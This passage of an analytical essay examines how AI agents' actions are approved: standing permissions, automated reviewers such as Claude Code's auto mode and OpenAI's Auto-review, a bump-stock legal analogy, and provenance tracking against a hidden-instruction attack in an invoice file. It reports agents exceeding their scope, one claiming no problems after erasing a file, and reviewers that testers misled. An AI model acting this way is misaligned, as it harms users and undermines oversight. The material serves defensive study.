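The figures support standing permissions indirectly. If a product asks too often, many users will write their own permissions, and write them badly. A company that wants people to be safe should therefore make it easy to write good ones. Some people still want to be asked. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 22.4% of respondents refused to give blanket permission. People who turn on automatic approval may also keep paying attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users approved actions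 automatically more often than beginners but also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have replaced approving with watching, which still requires them to be present.

Permissions can also be too narrow. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tested models that predict which permissions a task will need and remove the rest. One model removed a necessary permission in 11% of tasks and another did so in 21%. The agent can ask for the missing permission if a person is nearby, but if it is working overnight, the task can fail.

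### Automated review

Standing permissions now often come with automated review, in which software or a second model checks each action and allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. The user gives general permission for a task, and the second model checks individual actions that the fixed rules don't settle. Each of those actions gets its own check, as it would under per-action authorisation, but the check involves no human judgement.

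Claude Code's version is called auto mode. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that the user's deny and ask rules still apply. Claude Code suspends the broadest allow rules, which permit any shell command or any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the check. It restores these rules when the user leaves auto mode.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the rest of the process. Reading files and editing them inside the project folder need no review, since reading changes nothing and the user can reverse a bad edit. Most other actions go to a classifier, a language model whose only job is to allow or block them. It works in two stages:

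1. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and blocks when in doubt.
2. If the first stage blocks an action, the second examines the same material again, this time reasoning through it in writing, and can overturn the block.

The first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, and the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%. At 0.4%, a job of 600 such calls would have two or three needless blocks.

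The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one might win approval for a bad action, or the files and web pages the agent has read, because attackers can plant instructions in them. This partly answers Wang and colleagues, who objected that text that misleads an agent may also mislead its checker. But it also leaves the classifier without some useful facts. If the agent cancels a computing job by its number, the classifier may have no information about whose job it is.

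When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to continue. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. Anthropic reports that auto mode caught the mismatch.

After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks, but not the session total. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action Claude Code asked about. If the agent has no way to ask anyone, the program stops.

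OpenAI's Auto-review has a similar design, except that it checks only the actions that would leave the sandbox. In the sample that Trębacz and colleagues describe, it approved 713 of 720 such actions. After the seven refusals, the agent found another way forward four times and stopped to ask the user three times. The user therefore got three questions instead of 720, which is roughly the 200-fold reduction that OpenAI advertises. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex tells the agent after a refusal not to pursue the same result through a workaround. It ends the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last fifty reviews. Both companies thus treat repeated refusals as a sign that a person should check what the agent is doing.

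Auto mode quickly became the default, so a growing number of people now have to switch on individual approval if they want it. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user had already chosen another mode. In October Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow on the same plans. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) notes that version 2.1.283 extended the default to interactive sessions on every plan.

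### How well the reviewers work

Automated reviewers miss some overreach. In Anthropic's early tests, auto mode let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond its task. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's reviewer stopped 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach. The two tests used different actions, so they don't show which product is better. Anthropic has found its classifier much better than people at stopping dangerous commands, though the size of the gap depends on how attentive the people were.

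In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

An independent test suggests that clearer permissions would prevent many such errors. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 tasks with deliberately incomplete instructions. One task was to delete old experiment files, but the request didn't specify whose. The agents often chose targets outside the intended scope, and the reviewers approved between 54% and 93% of those actions. In 132 of the 143 cases, the agent had broken a restriction that appeared in neither the request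 nor its tools' output.

The researchers then added a sentence that set out the scope, such as a limit to files that belonged to one named user and one part of the project. They submitted the same actions to the reviewers again, with and without the sentence:

| Reviewer | Out-of-scope actions approved, before → after | Permitted actions blocked, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
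| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

The reviewer missed fewer bad actions and needlessly blocked fewer good ones, although for Codex the fall in needless blocks could be due to chance. Normally a stricter reviewer catches more bad actions but also blocks more good ones. Replacing the reviewer with a stronger model didn't have the same effect. For Codex and Qwen Code it brought no improvement, and for Claude Code the stronger model refused to answer many of the requests, which the software counted as blocks. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the sentence included, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

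This is the best evidence that a well-drawn limit is more useful than a cleverer judge. An important weakness is that the researchers took each sentence from the answer key, so it left nothing out. An ordinary user would have to realise in advance that ownership mattered, and Wang and colleagues doubt that people can foresee everything an agent will do. But only eight such sentences covered all 128 tasks, so a few good rules may cover many tasks in familiar kinds of work.

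Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test deliberate attacks, which used hostile text to try to make an agent leak data or commit fraud. Trajectory Labs tried 72 attacks ten times each, and Anthropic reports that none succeeded against its current models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against those models with the permission checks off, so most of the resistance came from the models rather than the reviewer. The reviewer's effect is clearer with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where the success rate was 19.03% with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. Separately, the safety company Apollo Research invented attacks on auto mode itself. Anthropic used some of them to improve the classifier, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% on attacks that included some Anthropic had never been able to study.

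### Permissions that outlive their purpose

A permission that made sense for one project can remain in force long after the project ends. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. After giving Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, access to a folder, they found no way to revoke that access within the app. New sessions started without it, but a reopened old session still had it. They also surveyed 21 designs from researchers, of which only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

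Claude Code makes standing permissions easier to withdraw. A user can list every saved permission rule and delete one while the agent is working, and Anthropic says the change applies from the agent's next tool call. But someone who has forgotten a rule is unlikely to look for it.

Withdrawing a permission gets harder when one agent hands part of a task to another, along with some of its authority. South calls this problem largely unsolved, because cancelling the first agent's access may not cancel the access it passed on. A cancelled agent's registration can also remain on other services, where an attacker might later use it.

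Permissions should end automatically, either on a set date or after a set number of operations, so that forgotten ones don't stay in force. A permission may then run out halfway through a long night's work, but that seems acceptable for anything that can move money or delete records.

### Trusting the reviewer

A user who stops approving actions has to trust the model that approves them instead, and often the same company made both that model and the agent. Michael and Roesner complain that commercial agents tend to offer either constant prompts or a reviewer that users can barely inspect or control. Sometimes users don't know they have a reviewer. Michael and Roesner found that the Claude chatbot, when set to "Needs approval", created an email draft without asking them, and they could stop this only by blocking the tool altogether.

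OpenAI's own engineers are also cautious about Auto-review. Trębacz and colleagues say that testers misled it into approving commands. They add that it isn't a defence against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look innocent or do its damage inside the sandbox, which Auto-review doesn't check.

Using two models still has advantages over using one. OpenAI trains the main agent to finish the user's task, which gives it an incentive to treat an approval as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run. If the two have different information and different jobs, they are less likely to make the same mistake, though models from one company could still share a blind spot.

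Leaving the reviewer less to decide is better protection. A deny rule blocks the actions it covers even if the reviewer would approve them, and a sandbox limits the damage from actions the reviewer wrongly approves. Huang and Zhou recommend nesting these limits, from restrictions on files and networks out to a cap on total spending, so that an outer limit can contain what an inner one misses. But Anthropic warns that a rule that recognises commands by their wording can miss the same program in a different form, and recommends a sandbox where a restriction has to hold.

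Instructions in conversation are weaker still. If a user tells Claude not to publish any code, auto mode's classifier treats that as a reason to block publishing. But the instruction can get lost in a long session, as Summer Yue's apparently did, so Anthropic advises anyone who needs a firm guarantee to write a deny rule.

Anthropic has made auto mode the default but still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to the systems their customers rely on. Supporters of standing permissions can accept this recommendation, since the permission for an overnight job can let the agent edit and test code until morning and include an ask rule that holds the release until someone is awake to read it.

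## What counts as one input: the bump-stock ruling

The argument's first premise is that a disconnector ties each shot to a separate human input. A bump stock, an accessory that lets a shooter fire a rifle faster, casts doubt on that premise. A semiautomatic rifle with a bump stock keeps its disconnector and still fires only one shot each time the trigger moves, but it can fire 400 to 800 rounds a minute, which at the top of that range rivals an M16 on automatic.

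In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Garland v. Cargill* that a semiautomatic rifle with a bump stock is not a machine gun under federal law. The justices disagreed about whether to count the trigger's movements or the shooter's acts. Anyone who counts a user's approvals of an agent's actions faces the same choice.

### The law and the accessory

The National Firearms Act of 1934 defines a machine gun as a weapon that fires more than one shot "automatically", "without manual reloading" and "by a single function of the trigger". Congress didn't define "automatically" or "single function of the trigger".

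With a bump stock, the rifle slides back and forth while the trigger finger stays still. Recoil from each shot drives the rifle back and moves the trigger away from the finger. The shooter's other hand then pushes the rifle forward, which presses the trigger against the finger and fires the next shot. The rifle keeps firing until the shooter stops pushing or runs out of ammunition.

ATF had concluded more than ten times that bump stocks didn't turn rifles into machine guns. In October 2017, a gunman in Las Vegas used them to fire hundreds of rounds into a concert crowd in a few minutes, killing 58 people and wounding more than 500. In 2018, ATF issued a rule that classed bump stocks as machine guns and required owners to destroy them or hand them in. Michael Cargill handed in two and sued, arguing that the law gave ATF no authority to issue the rule.

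### Counting the trigger's movements

Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, read "function of the trigger" as the physical movement of the trigger that fires the gun. A semiautomatic rifle's trigger has to reset after each shot before the rifle can fire again, so every further shot comes from a new function. A bump stock only shortens the time between functions. Thomas compared a rifle with a bump stock to one fired by a shooter with a "lightning-fast trigger finger", which nobody would call a machine gun.

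ATF had argued that the shooter pulls the trigger once and the bump stock does the rest. Thomas answered that the definition doesn't depend on whether the finger pulls the trigger or the rifle bumps the trigger against the finger, or on whether the shooter has help.

He also accused ATF and the dissent of inconsistency. A skilled shooter can bump-fire an ordinary semiautomatic rifle without any accessory. If one pull followed by steady pressure is a single function, that rifle also fires many shots by a single function, and every semiautomatic rifle would be a machine gun, a conclusion ATF and the dissenters rejected. Sotomayor replied that bump firing without the accessory demands far more of the shooter, who must control the recoil by strength and skill.

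### Counting the shooter's acts

According to Sotomayor, a "function of the trigger" is the act that starts continuous fire, regardless of how the trigger moves afterwards. An M16 shooter pulls the trigger once and keeps pressing it backward, while a bump-stock shooter starts the rifle firing once and keeps pressing the rifle forward. She saw no important difference between them, since both act once and then maintain pressure.

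Her historical evidence was strong. The president of the National Rifle Association, who proposed the phrase at a congressional hearing in 1934, equated a single function of the trigger with a single pull. He was describing the shooter's action when he explained that with an ordinary pistol "you must release the trigger and pull it again".

The Department of Justice's *Reply Brief for the Petitioners*, which defended ATF's rule, proposed a similar test, under which a single "volitional motion" that starts a run of shots counts as one function. The department described a weapon that fires many bullets after someone presses a button, which then bobs up and down with each shot. Cargill's lawyers had suggested that only the press would count. The department replied that a trigger moving against a motionless finger is no different from the bobbing button. Anyone who thinks that only the trigger's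 movement matters will find this hard to answer.

The brief also quoted a finding by the trial court, which had ruled for ATF, that a person firing with a bump stock is "mentally" just "pressing forward". The majority thought this took more control, because too much or too little pressure stops the rifle from firing. But the shooter keeps the pressure right by holding the rifle properly, without deciding on each shot.

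At 400 to 800 rounds a minute, the rifle fires every 0.15 to 0.075 seconds, which hardly leaves time to decide on each shot. An ordinary shooter who pulls the trigger for each shot fires about once a second. Both fire one shot per trigger movement, so you can't tell from that ratio how fast the gun fires or whether anyone thought about each shot.

### The Ithaca 37 in court

The majority had a second reason for its decision. Even if a bump stock did produce many shots from a single function of the trigger, Thomas wrote, it would not do so "automatically", because the shooter has to keep pushing the rifle forward. He compared it to the Ithaca 37, an old pump shotgun that a shooter can slamfire. ATF held that a shooter who keeps its trigger back fires many shots by a single function, but conceded that the gun doesn't fire them automatically, because the shooter has to work the pump for each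 one. Thomas argued that pushing a rifle forward is just as much an additional input as pumping a shotgun, so ATF had to treat the two guns alike.

Sotomayor replied in a footnote that the shooter still has to reload the Ithaca 37 by hand, and that the Act excludes guns that need manual reloading. A rifle with a bump stock reloads itself, and the stock also takes over the work of repeatedly pulling the trigger. Thomas considered this irrelevant because ATF had excluded the shotgun for a separate reason, that it doesn't fire automatically.

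Whatever its legal merit, Thomas's comparison leaves out a difference that matters for the argument about agents. A shooter has to pump the Ithaca 37 for each new shot, but can fire hundreds of shots from the bump-stock rifle with one continuous push. The table compares five shots from each kind of gun, with the first round already loaded. The last column includes pump strokes but not the effort of maintaining pressure.

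| Gun | Movements of the trigger | Separate acts by the shooter |
|---|---|---|
| Semiautomatic, pulled for each shot | Five | Five |
| Semiautomatic with a bump stock | Five | One |
| Ithaca 37, trigger held back | One | Five: one pull and four pump strokes |
| Automatic, trigger held back | One | One |

The Ithaca 37 shotgun requires a separate human act for each shot even though it has no disconnector, while a rifle with a bump stock has a disconnector but doesn't require a separate act. The first premise is therefore true of an ordinary semiautomatic rifle, but not because of the disconnector alone.

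### The law since 2024

Justice Samuel Alito, who joined the majority, wrote that the Congress of 1934 would have seen no material difference between a machine gun and a rifle with a bump stock. But he thought the text of the law's definition was clear and that Congress could amend it.

Four days after the ruling, Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a ban by unanimous consent, but a Republican senator blocked it (The Washington Times, 2024). Heinrich introduced the bill again in April 2025, with the Republican Susan Collins among its co-sponsors. The U.S. Senate's *Banning Unlawful Machinegun Parts Act* (2025) would prohibit devices designed to make a semiautomatic gun fire materially faster. It would also cover parts that do this by removing the need for "a separate movement for each individual function of the trigger". The legal test would thus consider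 the rate of fire and the shooter's movements, neither of which affects the majority's count. The bill tracker BillTrack50 lists it as in committee and records no vote.

In July 2024 a federal court in Texas applied the majority's method to another device, the forced reset trigger, and held that two models were not machine guns. This kind of trigger returns to its starting position after each shot even though the shooter keeps pressing. Sotomayor's dissent had warned about these triggers, saying they make a semiautomatic rifle feel much like an M16 to the person firing it. The Department of Justice (2025) cited the Texas decision and *Cargill* when it announced a settlement with Rare Breed Triggers, which sells the triggers.

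The Department of Justice promised in its *Settlement Agreement* (2025) not to enforce the machine-gun ban against people who possess or transfer these triggers. The promise covers only triggers that reset after every round and excludes those for handguns. According to KRGV's *Justice Department deal ends a ban on an aftermarket trigger*, the government had argued for years that constant finger pressure on such a trigger keeps a rifle firing much like an automatic. The gun-control group Giffords said the deal had "effectively legalized machine guns".

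State law can still be stricter. ATF's *Rare Breed Triggers' FRT-15s and Wide-Open Triggers (WOTs) Return* (2026) notes that some states ban forced reset triggers and that the agency won't return seized ones to places where owning them is illegal. More than a dozen states and Washington, DC, had sued over the new policy. Bloomberg Law's *States Drop Suit Over DOJ Reversal on Forced Reset Gun Triggers* (2026) reports that they dropped the case in April 2026, after the government kept its promise not to send the triggers back to those states. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Forced Reset Triggers* records that they dropped it without prejudice, so they may sue again.

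In May 2026 ATF deleted the two sentences that its 2018 rule had added to the federal definition of a machine gun. The notice (Federal Register, 2026) gives no new definition of "single function of the trigger" and leaves the phrase to the statute and the courts. This leaves some questions open, such as the status of bump stocks that use an internal spring, which the Supreme Court did not consider. In October 2026 the Justice Department also stopped enforcing some other provisions of the 1934 Act after a judge declared large parts of it unconstitutional, according to CBS News' *DOJ says it won't enforce provisions of 1934 firearms law*.

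### Reflex clicks

None of these decisions establishes which design is safer. Welty (2024), a law professor at the University of North Carolina, explains in *Supreme Court* that the case was mostly about whether ATF's rule fitted the statute. Thomas wrote that Congress could have based its definition on the rate of fire but hadn't. Alito joined him but accepted that a bump stock can make a rifle as lethal as a machine gun. The majority opinion is therefore not evidence that authorising each action with one input is safe enough. The dissent doesn't show that such a rule is useless, either. The opinions are still useful as examples of two ways to count inputs.

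Suppose an agent shows a user 40 permission prompts in a minute, and the user clicks "allow" on each without reading it. Under the majority's approach, an approval gate would record 40 separate authorisations, because each click released one action. Under the dissent's approach, the 40 clicks may amount to one authorisation, because the user decided at the start to let everything through and the later clicks only keep the run going, as the forward push does with a bump stock.

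That reading goes further than the dissent, however. Sotomayor accepted that even a very fast sport shooter fires one shot per pull, and she didn't ask how much thought went into each pull. Like a trigger pull, a reflex click is a movement the person makes. Treating 40 such clicks as one authorisation requires counting decisions rather than movements, which neither side did. The argument from the disconnector needs that stricter count because its third premise is that a person judges each action.

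Counting decisions has a practical drawback that resembles Thomas's complaint about inconsistency. Two users could click the same button on the same prompt, one after reading it carefully and the other while talking on the phone. If only the first click counts as an authorisation, the gate can't apply the rule, because it receives the same signal from both. A machine can at least detect trigger movements and clicks.

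### Software that clicks "allow"

A user can also run a small program that clicks "allow" whenever a prompt appears. This is closer to the bump stock than reflex clicking is, because the user acts once, by starting the program, and the approvals follow without further movement. The gate still records one approval for each action, but by the dissent's count there has been only one human input.

Even Cargill's lawyers might have agreed with the dissent on this point. They had to explain why a gun becomes a machine gun when a motor repeatedly works its trigger, as ATF has held since 1982. According to the Department of Justice, they suggested that a court could treat the motor's switch as the trigger. By the same reasoning, the user gives the real approval by starting the clicking program, and that approval covers everything the agent does afterward.

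The program is therefore a standing permission with no limits, because it approves every prompt until someone stops it. It also leaves a misleading record, since the 40 approvals seem to come from a person who may have been out of the room. If something goes wrong, an investigator could conclude that the user saw and accepted the harmful action. A user who doesn't want to answer prompts would do better to openly grant a limited permission.

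The designer of a gate can make such programs harder to use, for instance by requiring a fingerprint for each approval. Every action would then require a human act again, but a person can touch a sensor as thoughtlessly as they click a button. The designer could also limit the pace, in the spirit of Heinrich's bill, by keeping the "allow" button inactive for five seconds after each prompt appears. This would give the user time to read the request, but they could spend it looking at something else. The only way to learn whether people use that time to judge the request is to mix some wrong actions in with the right ones and see which they refuse.

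## What counts as one action of an AI agent

A rule of one approval per action also has to define how much each approval allows. In a rifle, the mechanism limits each trigger pull to one cartridge. The bullet may hit nothing or pass through two people, but it can't load another cartridge or fire a different gun. The argument's second premise is that a tool call is a unit comparable to a single shot.

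An agent's actions are harder to count than a gun's shots. Suppose an agent corrects a misspelt name in a customer database. It has typed a few characters, run a command, made a tool call, finished one item in a plan to tidy the database, and given the company an accurate record. All five descriptions are correct, but requiring approval for each keystroke could produce a dozen prompts, while requiring it for each outcome would produce one.

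### The light switch

Philosophers disagree about how to count actions. A standard example comes from Donald Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). Someone flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler that somebody is home. Davidson holds that the person did one thing, which can be described in four ways. Alvin Goldman counted flipping the switch and turning on the light as separate acts, since a person can do one without the other. A seminar handout, *Act individuation and basic acts* (2004), gives an argument for Goldman's view. If John kills Smith by pulling a trigger, the pull caused the gun to go off but the killing apparently didn't, so they seem to be two acts. Davidson's side can reply that the killing consisted in pulling the trigger, so it did cause the gun to go off, however odd that sounds. Goldman's method also has odd results.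 According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, it implies that a man who pumps water at noon while smiling has performed three different pumpings.

The designer of an approval gate can use one part of Davidson's account without settling this dispute. The person in the example had a reason to turn on the light but no reason to alert the prowler, even though both were the same act. Approval also depends on how an action is described. A user who allows an agent to "run the project's tests" agrees to the action under that description. If the tests also delete a folder, then by Davidson's count the user approved the action that deleted it but never agreed to a deletion. A gate that only counts actions would not detect the problem, because one approval released one action.

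### Commands with hidden effects

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives a more harmful example. An agent runs a standard command to build a program that uses an outside package containing malicious code. The approval prompt shows an ordinary build command, but the build also reads the user's private login key and changes a settings file.

Researchers collected 290 public reports of problems with agents' access to files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated a possible attack, and 83 described a weakness that nobody had shown to cause damage. In 31 reports, part of the problem was that the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. Some of the commands were long and hard to read. In one test, the researchers asked OpenAI's Codex to replace a single word in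 a file, and it requested approval for a script with its own error checks and a search to confirm the result. Short commands can be even less informative. "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in setup.py.

The 31 reports don't show how often prompts mislead people, since users are more likely to post about a disaster than about a prompt that worked. The researchers also labelled only 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label the whole set and reviewed its labels. Automatic approval, where no one reads a prompt at all, was another common problem. It appeared in 80 reports, a few of which also involved misleading prompts.

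Asking the agent to describe the effects in plain language wouldn't reliably help, because the agent often doesn't know them either. In 68% of the reports that made the agent's reaction clear, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In one report, the agent erased a file and right after that announced that no problems had occurred. In 40% of the cases where the researchers could tell whether the user recovered the data, the loss was permanent.

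Conversely, several tool calls can carry out a single decision. To book a train, an agent might search for times, reserve a seat, enter the passenger's name and pay. If each call needed approval, the agent would ask the user four times about one decision, whether to buy the ticket.

### Scheduled jobs and delegated work

Agents can also take actions that cause further actions later. For example, an agent can use a single tool call to create a scheduled job that runs a program every night for a year. The approval gate still records one approval and one executed action, because the nightly runs never pass through it.

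Some delayed effects are harder to notice. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that runs a coding agent's command, gives a language model a report of the command's effects, and keeps the changes only if the model allows them. The model is instructed to look for behaviour the command has set up to happen later, such as the next time someone installs the software or starts the computer, and not to assume a command is safe just because the report shows no network activity. A program that will send data next Tuesday may do nothing suspicious today, although the report might reveal the file it has added.

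*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) bases the need for approval on a file's location. Its agents, which help scientists run computations, may edit files in the user's project folders without approval but must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory. One reason is the shell profile, a file of commands that runs whenever the user opens a command window. An agent that could change this file freely might alter its own permission settings. Edits to a project file and to the shell profile could each be one line long, so a rule based on edit size would treat them alike.

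Delay also causes problems when someone has knowingly approved the later action. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) considers a message waiting in a queue. Before it goes out, the recipient's contact details may change, or the person who approved it may change their mind. If the delivery confirmation gets lost, the agent can't tell whether the message arrived, and trying again could send two messages on one approval.

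An agent can also start other agents and give each part of the task. Starting an agent may take one call, but the new agent can make hundreds. If each of those calls needs approval, the user receives prompts from an agent they may not know exists. If the approval to start the agent covers all the new agent's calls, the user has granted a standing permission. Zhou and Zhang add that the second agent can keep working after the first has changed its plan.

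Limits that work for one agent can also fail for several. Suppose a user wants one projector and gives two agents permission to buy one each. The user may end up with two projectors even though neither agent exceeds its limit. To prevent this, the software would need to keep a shared count and handle requests one at a time. Otherwise, both agents could check the count before either had bought a projector. Bounded Agents, one design in Zhou and Zhang's survey, keeps such a record of a session's history and spending, and its guarantee depends on deciding requests one at a time.

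### A cycling club's mailing list

An invented example shows how much the choice of unit matters. The secretary of a cycling club with 240 members asks an agent to update the membership list and tell everyone about the annual meeting. The agent plans to update the list, send a notice and arrange reminders. It makes four tool calls:

1. It reads the membership list.
2. It sends the shell a single line containing three commands. They make a backup of the list, run a script that corrects 30 addresses and removes 12 lapsed members, and delete the backup.
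3. It tells a mailing tool to send the notice to the remaining 228 members.
4. It creates a scheduled job that will email a reminder to all 228 on each of the next four Mondays.

The first call reads the list and changes nothing. The second creates one file, changes 42 records and deletes one file, which makes 44 effects. The third sends 228 emails. The fourth creates one scheduled job, which later sends 4 × 228 = 912 emails. The total is 44 + 228 + 1 + 912 = 1,185 effects.

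Approving every effect separately would take hours. Wang and colleagues distinguish four broader levels of approval: per command, per tool call, per plan and per session. The table applies these levels to the cycling club, counting each call that doesn't use the shell as one command.

| What the secretary approves | Approvals | Average effects per approval | What the secretary may not see |
|---|---|---|---|
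| Each command | 6 | About 198 | Which members the script removes, and how the commands fit together |
| Each tool call | 4 | About 296 | The deletion of the backup, at the end of a long line |
| The plan | 1 | 1,185 | The script, the backup and any departure from the plan |
| The session | 1 | 1,185, plus those of any later task | All the individual actions, since the agent has yet to propose them |

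The averages hide large differences between calls. The first call has no effects, and the fourth has 913. A secretary who gave each prompt equal attention would devote a quarter of it to the first call, which only reads a list.

Approving each command has an advantage here because deleting the backup gets its own prompt, so the secretary can refuse and keep a copy of the old list. If one prompt covers the whole tool call, the secretary has to notice the deletion in the middle of some code, and can't refuse it without also refusing the update.

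But the plan is easier to judge. If it gives the number of reminders, the secretary can see that each member will receive five emails about one meeting and may decide that this is too many. This is hard to see from the individual commands, since one prompt covers the notice and another the reminders. People also seem to disagree with plans more in practice, as Anthropic's users reject them far more often than individual actions.

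Approving a plan is a weak check because much of the plan is still undecided. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view that actions are processes whose details can change while they are under way. Someone buttering toast can speed up, move to another room or never finish. Similarly, an agent carrying out "update the list" can choose a different script or decide that 50 members have lapsed instead of 12. An approval gate can compare a proposed email with the exact email that someone approved, but it has no equally exact way to check whether a script falls within "update the list".

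The secretary needs to know the least when approving a whole session. That approval covers the membership list and anything else the secretary asks for that afternoon, so its safety depends on the limits attached to it.

### The invoice file

Sometimes none of these levels gives the person enough information. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". One supplier's note contains hidden instructions from an attacker, which lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into report.csv. Several steps later, the agent asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

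The request looks harmless because the user has allowed the agent to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the auditor expects a report. The email is forbidden only because of what the agent put in the file earlier. This is a cumulative violation, a breach of the user's instructions that shows only when an action is seen together with earlier ones. An email to a forbidden address would not be a cumulative violation, because it is visibly wrong by itself.

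Approving the plan might not reveal the problem, since "prepare the report and send it to the auditor" is exactly what the user wanted. Approving each step wouldn't reveal it either, unless the user remembered what had gone into the file. A gun doesn't have quite this problem, because earlier shots don't change what the next trigger pull does.

The researchers' solution is to record where each file's contents came from. The record comes from software that observes the agent's tool calls and their effects, so it doesn't depend on the agent's own account. If L(x) is the set of sources behind file x, and the agent reads files a and b before writing file c, the record follows this rule:

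L(c) ⊇ L(a) ∪ L(b)

The sources of the new file include all the sources of the files the agent used to make it, even files it copied nothing from. The software therefore keeps track of a sensitive source when the agent renames or rewrites a file.

But a legitimate summary also comes from the invoice rows, so the software can't block every file that has the rows among its sources. It also has to check how the agent derived the file, because adding up a column of amounts is allowed and copying the rows is not. When the agent proposes an action, the software compares the action's combined effect with the user's instructions and classifies it as allowed, a violation or unknown (meaning that the record is incomplete).

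Hossain and colleagues first tested whether people make better decisions when they can see this history. They divided 80 unpaid volunteers, recruited through social media, equally among four versions of the approval prompt. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests, for a total of 960. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and each task had up to 12 steps.

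| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details as well | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact details, the user's instructions and a chronological log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 seconds |
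| The same facts, with a summary linked to the relevant steps | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 seconds |

With an ordinary prompt, people approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Giving them more information reduced this to 32.5%, which was most of the improvement. They also became slightly more likely to reject legitimate requests, but this change was much smaller, so the extra information didn't just make them refuse everything.

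Every fact in the linked summary was also in the log. In the invoice case, the summary showed that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that the email would send it to the auditor. It didn't label this a violation, so the volunteer still had to compare it with the instruction to send only totals. The share of unsafe requests that volunteers approved fell from 32.5% to 24.2%. After adjustment for factors such as the type of task, the estimated drop was 7.9 percentage points. The 95% credible interval, the range in which the true difference probably lies, ran from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more, so the summary may have made no difference.

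Volunteers who had the summary still approved 22 of the 80 cumulative violations, compared with 29 of 80 for those who had the log. The summary didn't help when the violation depended on a chain of several steps: both groups approved 7 of 30. One sentence may be too short to explain how information passed through three or four files. A mistaken summary could also mislead people who would have found the truth in the log, but the researchers haven't tested this yet.

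The volunteers also knew far less about the tasks than a person supervising their own agent would. But half of the requests they saw were unsafe, and someone who sees one unsafe request in a thousand may pay less attention.

### Blocking without asking

The researchers then tested the monitoring software without any human reviewers. They ran two agents on tasks that contained an attack. Each agent did 120 runs with the software only observing and 120 with it blocking any action it classified as a violation or unknown. The first agent carried out an unsafe action in 52 runs (43.3%) when the software only observed and in 6 runs (5.0%) when it could block actions. For the second agent, the number fell from 58 to 7.

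Blocking interfered little with legitimate work. Out of 120 harmless runs, the first agent completed 104 without blocking and 100 with it, and the second completed 110 without and 106 with.

In a further test, the complete software detected 69 of 80 cumulative violations. It detected 48 when the researchers removed the links between files, and only 16 when they removed its memory of what had already happened in the task. Software that judges each action separately therefore misses most of these violations, as would a person who saw only the latest request.

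These results come from a controlled setting in which the software normally had a complete record. When the researchers hid part of the record, the software detected 51 of the 80 violations, and blocking every unknown action reduced the share of harmless tasks completed to 76.7%. Attacks designed to evade the software also succeeded more often, producing 12 unsafe actions in 120 runs instead of 6. Both agents used small language models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, so the 43.3% is a poor guide to how often the best current agents would misbehave.

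Still, this is evidence against treating separate human approval as the natural protection for each step. The software enforced one instruction throughout the task without needing any human decisions. Hossain and colleagues suggest asking a person about the unknown cases and explaining what evidence is missing. This would reserve people's attention for requests that the software can't resolve.

### Holding effects back

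Someone who accepts all this can still defend the second premise, because engineers can choose what counts as one action for approval. They can let the agent prepare its work freely and hold back the effects until a defined point, such as sending, paying, publishing or deleting. A person then approves what will happen at that point, however many tool calls led up to it.

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a system that gives the agent what looks like the user's normal set of files but stores any changes separately. After each command, YoloFS lists the changes for the agent, which can go back to an earlier version if it notices a mistake. The user reviews the remaining changes at the end, and only the user can decide whether to apply them to the real files.

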